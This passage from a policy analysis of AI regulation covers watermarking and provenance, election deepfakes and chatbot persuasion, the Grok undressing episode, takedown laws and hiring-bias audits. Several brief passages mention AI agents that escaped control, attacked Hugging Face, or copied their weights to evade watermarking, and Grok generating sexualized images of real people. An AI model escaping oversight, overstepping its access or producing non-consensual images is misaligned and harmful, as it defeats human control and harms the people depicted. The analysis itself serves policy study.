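Platforms could also display the records of genuine photographs. From 2028, California will require makers of new cameras, phones and recorders to let users embed a record of origin. Such a record could help a reporter prove that a picture of police violence is real, but it could also expose the person who took it. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with people who film abuses, complained that the rule on signed records in the second draft of the EU's code did not address privacy. The final version discourages companies from adding private information to the optional details. A statute should go further and forbid devices and generators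 from including a user's name or location unless the user asks for it.

### Open models and small apps

Provenance rules are weakest against the people most determined to deceive. A text watermark usually depends on software that runs alongside the model, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave that software out. One open model is enough for someone who wants to produce unmarked fakes.

The EU's code encourages, but does not require, developers to build watermarks into the model itself so that companies using it don't have to add their own. WITNESS listed open models among the areas where the draft needed strengthening. Developers of open models don't have to forbid users from removing metadata, since a note in the documentation is enough. A watermark trained into the weights would be harder to remove, though further training might erase it.

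The four invented companies differ in what they must mark and how likely they are to comply. The frontier developer has to mark its output in both the EU and California. The companion-chatbot company has to mark its longer replies in the EU, even though another company trained its model. The hiring vendor has nothing to mark because it produces scores rather than text or pictures. The nudify app is covered in the EU whatever its size, but in California only if it attracts more than a million visitors a month. Its owner is unlikely to comply because they already have reason to hide.

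California has chosen a better target, the websites that distribute open models. From January 2027, they may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that lacks the required disclosures. This could make unmarked generators harder for casual users to find, even though copies are already in circulation. Takedown laws matter more than watermarks to victims of fake sexual images, because the picture is still humiliating even if a perfect watermark labels it as fake.

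### What provenance can do about catastrophe

Some groups concerned with catastrophic risk support provenance rules. Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) asked Congress to require marks that are as hard to remove as possible, in the same package as licensing and strict liability for the most advanced systems. It listed this requirement next to its proposals on deepfakes, but relied on other measures against biological and chemical weapons, such as testing powerful models and keeping the most dangerous research out of training data. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) describes the same division in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which used provenance and watermarking against disinformation, and monitoring of advanced models against weapons and cyberattacks.

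Provenance is useful when a catastrophe would begin with a deception. A criminal might imitate a laboratory director's voice to get a dangerous sample released, or fake a video of a missile strike during a military crisis. Signing genuine messages and training staff to reject unsigned orders would protect laboratories and governments better than looking for AI watermarks, because a careful attacker will use a model that doesn't add them.

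A watermark might also help investigators trace dangerous instructions to the model that wrote them. If police found a pathogen protocol with Claude's watermark, they would know to ask Anthropic for its records, and Anthropic would know to look for a flaw in its safeguards. The watermark would not identify the user, since Anthropic's carries no information about people or conversations. Text watermarks also work poorly in protocols, because quantities and chemical names leave a model little choice of words.

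Companies can also log their outputs, or a fingerprint of each one, and check a suspicious document against the log. The EU's code makes this optional, limits how long companies may keep the data and gives users control over what companies log. These limits protect ordinary people's privacy, but the record may therefore be gone by the time an investigator asks for it. The two agendas conflict here, and a drafter who wants logs for weapons investigations should write a narrow rule for flagged conversations instead of extending a labeling law to everyone's output.

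None of this would stop the pathogen, and a watermark would not restrain an AI agent that had escaped control. A watermark in the messages between the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face might have helped an outsider work out whose agents they were. But the commands an agent uses to break into a computer have to be exact, so they leave little room for a watermark. If an agent copied its model's weights to another machine, it could run them there without the watermarking software.

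## Adding rules for election disinformation and sexual deepfakes

A provenance mark can show a viewer that software made a clip. This may protect a voter who would otherwise believe a faked speech, but it does little for a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, because most of them already know it is fake. Legislators often address both problems in one deepfake bill, although the two problems need quite different rules.

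### AI content in the 2024 and 2026 elections

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant behind it $6 million. The call became the standard example of what AI could do to an election, but researchers found few similar cases that year.

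The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found that about half the known cases from 2024 involved no intent to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. AI lowers the cost of making misinformation but not of getting people to see it. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* quotes the social scientist Herbert Chang, who thought that traditional formats were still more effective and that accounts with large followings used AI less. A catalog of known deepfakes leaves out any that nobody noticed, so it is better evidence about viral fakes than about fakes sent privately to small groups.

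Political campaigns used far more AI in their ads in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May and 164 by early September. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that the count reached 220 by October 11 and that the same researchers had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in 2024. The final spending total for 2026 was $187 million, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. One ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that Talarico never gave.

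Talarico won, which fits the headline finding of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. But one race in a bad year for Republicans can't show what effect the ad had, and Talarico might have won by more without it. Still, neither election gives legislators good evidence that AI fakes changed a result.

More than 70% of the ads counted by October had no AI disclaimer. The true share is probably higher, because the Wesleyan researchers searched for disclaimers, which made labeled ads easier to find. Some missing disclaimers hardly matter, since a campaign may have used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake.

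### Whether labels change minds

Viewers need some help. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which people found deepfakes at least as credible as real videos. But experiments suggest that a label lowers belief in a claim only slightly and may not make an argument less persuasive.

In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for labeling them as false. The AI label also made people doubt true headlines, so a law requiring it on everything made with AI would penalize an honest campaign that used AI to translate a leaflet.

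In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved people's views by 9.7 percentage points on average. Telling readers that AI had written the arguments made no significant difference, even though almost 95% of the people who saw a label about authorship believed it. This isn't surprising, because the merits of an argument for a tax cut don't depend on who wrote it.

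Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that many people still relied on a deepfake confession after a warning. Some did so even though they believed the warning, which should have made the video worthless to them as evidence. The three experiments were small, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, and none involved a real candidate.

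A label stating that a candidate never gave the speech shown in a video would probably work better than one stating that AI made the video. But someone has to decide what is false before attaching the first label, while software can attach an AI label automatically. A legislature can therefore require AI labels with much less risk of letting officials decide which political claims are true.

### Persuasion by chatbots

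*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviewed reasons why language models might be unusually persuasive, such as their wide knowledge and ability to tailor an argument to one person. Jones and Bergen also thought the effect might be negligible, because people already write very persuasive messages and AI arguments for opposing sides could cancel out.

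Later experiments found sizable effects. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

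Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Additional training for persuasion increased a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

A watermark would have changed little in Lin and colleagues' experiment, because the participants knew they were talking to AI. Outside experiments, few voters choose to debate a chatbot that supports the other side. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that political questions made up between 5% and 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations, and that people asked for facts much more often than for advice on whom to support. The UK AI Security Institute found that about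 one in eight British voters used chatbots for political information around the 2024 election, and that looking up political issues with one increased people's knowledge about as much as using a search engine. The greater danger is a popular chatbot whose owner secretly trains it to favor a candidate. A rule against that would require companies to disclose political instructions to the model, since a watermark would not reveal them.

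### Wrong answers about how to vote

A chatbot can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots and AI search tools tested on questions about voting. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

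In a nonprofit's test, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic objected because part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website.

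Other tests produced different error rates, partly because they measured different things. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found faults in 29% of answers, but more than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. About 12% of all answers were inaccurate or outdated, close to the October figure. ISD also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where errors are more likely. Bode and Groome report that the researcher Kevin Greene found answers on the time, place and manner of voting to be generally 92% to 95% accurate, with worse results in Spanish. CyberScoop reports a test in which error rates for Google's AI and ChatGPT fell from 6.9% and 8.2% in 2025 to zero in 2026, though the second round covered only three states.

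Better information can catch these errors, but a watermark can't, because it doesn't show whether a registration deadline is correct. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that deadlines, polling places and mail-ballot procedures vary between states, counties and precincts, and change with each election. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership with the nonprofit Democracy Works to show reliable voting information to people who ask for it. Legislators could require every large chatbot to show a link to the local election office beside any answer about how to vote. This is cheap and avoids punishing honest mistakes. Such penalties would be hard to defend under the First Amendment and might lead companies to refuse all election questions.

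Voters also ask chatbots whether a picture is real. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested how well chatbots answer such questions between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most of the chatbots couldn't identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had created the content themselves. Provenance rules could largely solve this problem for files that still carry a mark. A chatbot that accepts uploads should have to check them for signed records and watermarks before it answers, and should not treat a missing mark as proof that the file is genuine.

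### The liar's dividend

When voters know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on video can claim that the video is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Michigan was AI-generated.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by dismissing true scandals as misinformation. They did when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when people had seen video of it. The video result is encouraging, but the experiments took place before realistic AI video was common, and people may trust video less now. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters are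 tempted to decide they are "not going to believe anything." *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports the same worry among experts.

Marking AI content does little to help a reporter whose genuine video a politician calls fake. A signed record from the camera would help more, but if voters come to expect such records, a politician could dismiss video from an older phone because it has none. Election officials and campaigns could start by signing their own announcements and videos, so that reporters could check a suspicious clip against the originals.

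### Court rulings on election deepfakes

By December 2025, 26 states had laws on political deepfakes, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). Most ban deceptive fakes near an election or require a disclaimer. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that federal courts have blocked the laws in California and Hawaii because their breadth could discourage parody and satire.

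The California case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, began with a parody campaign ad that the political satirist Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024. It used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her qualifications. California then passed two laws. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly or recklessly distributing deceptive fakes of candidates in the 120 days before an election, and allowed anyone who received one to sue. It permitted parody only with a disclaimer as large as the largest other text in the video. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such fakes.

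In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He found that the law went far beyond defamation because it covered fakes that were merely likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, and that critics could answer false speech with more speech. The required disclaimer would have filled Kohls's entire screen. In August 2025, he struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment and AB 2655 under Section 230, the platform-immunity law.

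A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Minnesota's law has so far fared better. A federal judge there refused to block it in January 2025, partly because Kohls had labeled his videos as parody and the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe are real. That ruling was about who could sue, so it doesn't establish that the law is constitutional.

These rulings leave legislators several narrower options:

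- **Disclaimers on paid ads.** The Supreme Court upheld disclaimer rules for political ads in *Citizens United* (2010), and Judge Mendez left AB 2839's disclosure rule for audio-only content in place in his 2024 order. A short, legible notice on a paid ad would be much safer than one that covers a comedian's screen.
- **Lies about voting procedure.** In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court accepted that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. A cloned voice giving the wrong election day would qualify.
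- **Impersonating a campaign.** The U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026), a Senate bill introduced in July, would clarify that the existing ban on falsely claiming to speak for a campaign, or fraudulently raising money in its name, covers AI content.
- **Defamation.** Candidates keep their existing right to sue, slow as it is.

The disclaimer rule would have applied to the Paxton ad. Judging from the experiments, a disclaimer might not have changed many minds, but disclaimers cost campaigns little and help reporters identify which ads to check. A drafter should limit the rule to realistic depictions of real people doing or saying things they did not, so that a generated image of fictional people shaking hands would not need a disclaimer.

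### Grok and fake nudes that everyone knew were fake

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok posted the results as public replies under its own name. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online abuse, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million of the full set were sexualized, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

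The estimate for children comes from only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it a fifth too high or too low. The larger figure includes people in swimwear and underwear, and it doesn't separate edits of real people's photographs from images of invented people. The New York Times's estimate was lower but still came to at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

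xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on January 9 and announced five days later that it had blocked edits putting real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations.

Grok's name was on the reply, so viewers could see where these images came from, but that didn't help the women in them. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim by showing her body, or a plausible version of it, without her consent, and a label doesn't undo that. The image may also frighten her, since it proves that someone wanted to make it. Investigators can later use a provenance mark to identify the app that made the picture, but the victim mainly needs someone to prevent the image or remove it.

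### The 48-hour removal duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The act does not let victims sue, although *Mapping AI Policy* describes it as if it did.

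In April 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what appears to be the first conviction under the act, and the FTC sent letters reminding large platforms of the May deadline. Neither the plea nor the letters show how often platforms meet the 48-hour limit. The act would be easier to judge if it required platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how long they take to respond and what share they refuse.

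The removal duty came too late for the Grok episode, and it would have worked poorly against so many images. Grok produced three million sexualized images in eleven days, or about 190 a minute. If the first victim had filed a request at once and X had used its full 48 hours, Grok would have produced about 545,000 more in the meantime. Removal works better for a single picture posted by a classmate, though the whole school may still see it within an afternoon.

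The act's definitions also leave gaps. An "intimate" image must show nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes many of Grok's bikini pictures. A fake must also be indistinguishable from a real image to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. A defendant could argue that a picture with a large "AI-generated" label fails this test. If a court agreed, a provenance rule requiring such labels would weaken the victim's protection. Drafters can prevent this by stating that a label is no defense.

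Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warn that platforms will remove lawful content. The act does give them a financial incentive to do so. If a platform thinks a request has a 5% chance of being valid, leaving the picture up could carry an expected penalty of up to $2,500, while deleting it costs almost nothing. The act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. It has no procedure for the person who posted the picture to object, whereas American copyright law has one and also penalizes people who knowingly file false claims.

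This objection is serious, but weaker here than for election fakes. Moderators can usually see whether a picture shows nudity, and they should immediately reject a request to remove footage of a clothed politician giving a speech. Consent is harder to judge, so false requests most threaten adult performers and people who post their own pictures. A better statute would keep the 48-hour limit, let the poster appeal after removal and penalize anyone who knowingly files a false request. The picture would stay down during the appeal, because a delay in removing it would hurt a victim more than a delay in restoring it would hurt most posters.

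### Suing the maker and banning the tool

The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would add the missing right to sue. A victim could claim $150,000, without proving a financial loss, from someone who knowingly made a sexual deepfake to share it, or who shared it. The sum would rise to $250,000 if the deepfake is connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The bill will lapse if the House doesn't act before this Congress ends in January 2027. The version introduced in 2024 explicitly covered deepfakes labeled as fake, a clause that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks.

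Because the sum is fixed, no one has to put a monetary value on the victim's humiliation, but the victim still has to find a perpetrator who can pay. Legislators have therefore also targeted the tools used to make the deepfakes.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Punishes publication and requires removal within 48 hours | In force; removal duty since May 19, 2026 | Acts after the picture has spread |
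| DEFIANCE Act | Lets victims sue for a fixed sum | Passed the Senate in January 2026 | Culprit may be unknown or poor |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Bans tools made for sexual deepfakes, and generators without reasonable safeguards against them | In force since December 2, 2026 | Owners may be anonymous or abroad |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Makes it a crime to create or supply a nudify tool | Enacted | Covers tools built for nudifying, not general ones |

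The EU added its ban to the AI Act in this year's amendments. It covers images, video and sound, and applies both to companies that supply a tool and people who use one to make such content. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the hypothetical frontier developer could owe $700 million. The ban's second part matters most for a case like Grok, because xAI did not build Grok as a nudify app and could have argued that a ban limited to tools designed for nudifying didn't cover a general-use product.

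Since February 2026, it has been a separate crime in Britain to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it.

A ban on nudify apps raises few free-speech concerns, because the apps have almost no lawful use that an ordinary image editor doesn't serve. Enforcement is harder. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, after the sites had drawn 200 million visits in six months. About ten had gone offline in California by mid-2025, but new sites can replace them quickly. App stores are easier to regulate than the apps' owners, because Google and Apple are large companies that are easy to locate and able to pay penalties. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. A law could require both companies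 to search for and remove these apps.

The Future of Life Institute proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. These companies would have to cut off any customer they knew was using their services to create harmful deepfakes or to host models that create them. Requiring actual knowledge is sensible, because a company that had to look for deepfakes itself would have to inspect its customers' private data.

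### AI-made sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. American reports also rose, but they are harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025. According to Bloomberg, the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data collected for training AI. Those reports are important, but they don't show that anyone used AI to make new images.

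American law treats computer-made sexual images of children differently depending on whether the child is real. An altered picture of a real, identifiable child is illegal, and courts have generally denied it First Amendment protection. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made images of children who do not exist, because producing them had harmed no real child. The government can still prosecute people over such images if they are obscene. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI images of children at home, relying on an old ruling about private possession. The judge let charges of producing and distributing the images proceed, and the government appealed the dismissal.

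The reasoning in *Ashcroft* applies poorly to AI models trained on photographs of real abuse. In 2023, Stanford researchers confirmed more than 1,000 such images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Legislators could base a new law on the harm to the children in those images, but prosecutors would have to prove what was in the training data.

The same criminal law makes models hard to test, since a tester's own request could produce an illegal image. Federal law has a narrow defense for possessing fewer than three images and promptly destroying or reporting them, which is no help to someone who needs to run a thousand trials. There are three partial ways around this:

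1. Testers can check whether the model's filters refuse a request, with the image generator switched off so that no picture results.
2. They can test separately whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both should be presumed able to combine them.
3. They can scan the training data for digital fingerprints of known abuse images without looking at the pictures.

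None of these shows how the complete system behaves when someone tries to get around its filters. Britain's planned exemption for authorized testers would let them test this. Without limits, offenders could claim to be researchers, so an American version should name who may test, require secure offline computers, and make testers delete every image after recording the result.

### Duties that fit in a frontier-safety law

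The company behind the Grok episode also trains frontier models, so a frontier-safety law could have covered the episode, though California's SB 53 does not. Much of the necessary work is the same for fake nudes as for catastrophic risk. A developer that tests whether users can bypass its safeguards against bioweapon questions could use the same staff and methods to test its safeguards against fake nudes.

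If a law had required xAI to run 1,000 undressing attempts before release and fix the system until none succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 0.3%. Grok produced about 270,000 sexualized images a day. If users had made that many attempts on the fixed system, roughly 800 a day might have succeeded. That would have been a reduction of more than 99%, but still far too many. The law should therefore also require developers to monitor use after release and to switch off a feature when failures exceed a stated number.

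Incident reporting could also address both catastrophic and near-term harms. Legislators could add large-scale production of sexual deepfakes to the incidents that SB 53 requires frontier developers to report, usually within 15 days. For open models, the Future of Life Institute wanted developers to take all reasonable measures to prevent others from retraining a model for illegal purposes, and to be liable if they failed. A developer would have to test its safeguards against fine-tuning before publishing the weights. This is useful against both nudify apps and pathogen design.

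Persuasion is a less obvious candidate for a rule. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (separate from its code on marking content) already includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the largest models should assess. An American law could require developers to measure and publish how persuasive their models are, and whether accuracy falls as persuasiveness rises. It should not set a limit on political persuasion, because a federal official who could block a model for being too convincing could favor one party's arguments.

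The removal duty, the ban on nudify tools and the disclaimer for political ads shouldn't depend on a compute threshold. A nudify app would fall far below it, and a campaign that fakes an opponent's speech may not train a model at all. These rules should apply to anyone who supplies the tool, hosts the picture or pays for the ad.

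## Adding rules for discrimination: audits and impact assessments

A girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her soon learns that something has happened, but a rejected job applicant usually learns only that she didn't get the job. She may not know that software ranked her, and one rejection can't show that the software treats people like her worse than others. Much also depends on how the employer uses the scores.

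Liability, licensing, registration and provenance do less about discrimination than about the other near-term harms. Liability needs a claimant who suspects discrimination. A license issued at release can't account for a cutoff score chosen later. The EU's database will list hiring tools but not most of the employers that use them, and provenance rules mark content, so they don't apply to scores. Legislators have also turned to bias audits and impact assessments. In a bias audit, an outsider measures how a system has treated different groups. In an impact assessment, a company writes down whom its system could harm and how it will prevent that harm, usually before using the system. Both require someone to decide what counts as unfair.

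### Two calculations

Suppose a hiring tool passes 30% of men and 20% of women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for women it is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. That is below the federal four-fifths (80%) standard.

The number of applicants matters too. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, it would appear less than one time in a million. A small employer may never have enough applicants to tell whether a gap is due to the tool or to chance.

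The impact ratio also ignores whether the tool picks the right people. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that connects three measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of the people passed who would do the job well. The detection rate is the share of good applicants whom the tool passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it passes. If *p* is the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who would do the job well, then

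false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate.

Suppose the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, and that precision and detection are both 80% in each group. The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 500 | 200 |
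| Passed by the tool | 500 | 200 |
| Passed, and would do the job well | 400 | 160 |
| Passed, but unsuitable | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The vendor can truthfully advertise that its tool is equally precise for both groups and finds good applicants equally often, but a critic can correctly object that an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get through as one from group B, and that the impact ratio is 0.4. Improving one measure worsens another. For example, to reach a ratio of 0.8 without changing anything for group A, the tool would have to pass 400 people from group B, at least half of them unsuitable. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never passes an unsuitable applicant.

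The base rates may be wrong. If they come from old performance reviews by managers who marked group B down, part of the gap between 50% and 20% is discrimination that the tool has learned. So nobody can certify a tool as "unbiased" until someone has chosen a measure of bias and defended the data behind it. If a legislature leaves that choice to auditors, they will choose the measure that makes their client look best.

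### New York City's bias audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by race, sex and the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool.

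Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

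The low count doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgment. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this test. An employer may be exempt if a recruiter reads the score and then decides for herself, even if she nearly always agrees with the software. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

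The published audits include some unfavorable results. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and none of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of the 386 ratios in their smaller sample were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%.

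Missing data makes these ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool passed 40 of 200 applicants known to be Black and 25% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.8, and that another 100 applicants didn't state their race. If all 100 were Black, the true ratio would be (40/300)/0.25 = 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and (140/300)/0.25 = 1.87 if it passed them all. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and the figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the others.

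The law also lets auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants. Some audits gave imaginary applicants randomly generated scores, so the results show nothing about the tool.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued before enforcement began that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range. The hiring tool from the licensing example gives average scores of 70 to white applicants and 68 to Black applicants. If the groups are the same size, the median is 69, and 54% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants score above it. The audit reports a reassuring ratio of 0.85 but doesn't measure the ratio at a cutoff of 85, which is 0.67.

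Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained staff, a research division and a more aggressive commissioner, and now lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still measure the median.

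### Colorado's repeal and the EU's delay

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, took a broader approach. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to complete impact assessments. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April and that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Because no company ever had to comply with the original act, Colorado provides no evidence on whether impact assessments reduce discrimination.

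The new law drops the impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, the duty to prevent discrimination. It mostly requires transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes. A notice helps applicants who wouldn't otherwise know that software was involved, and human review may correct obvious mistakes. But each applicant sees only their own result, and the law doesn't require anyone to combine the results.

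The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a new clause in the law voids contract terms that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory acts. The clause is worth copying because, without it, a vendor with market power can make every customer pay for flaws in its model.

The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties, but they won't apply to hiring tools until December 2, 2027. Vendors will have to examine their training data for bias, keep technical records, test accuracy and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. Employers will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it. The act also lets vendors process sensitive data such as race, under safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias, which addresses one of the main difficulties in New York.

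The vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to check any of this. The act separately requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but a private warehouse company that ranks applicants doesn't have to.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform Workday and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday responded that it wasn't his employer. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which would make it an "employer" under the civil rights statutes.

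In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join his age claim. She found he had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score and rank applicants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The group might include hundreds of millions of people, but *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, from Mealey's, reports that Lin said widespread alleged discrimination "is not a basis for denying notice".

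Combining claims can expose a pattern that one applicant can't see, and discovery could eventually produce a better audit than any employer has published. It could also cover age discrimination, which a New York bias audit doesn't measure. But no court has decided that Workday's software discriminates. Workday argues that the federal age law doesn't let applicants sue over a practice that is neutral on its face, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have agreed. Lin refused to dismiss the claim in 2026, though a higher court may disagree with her.

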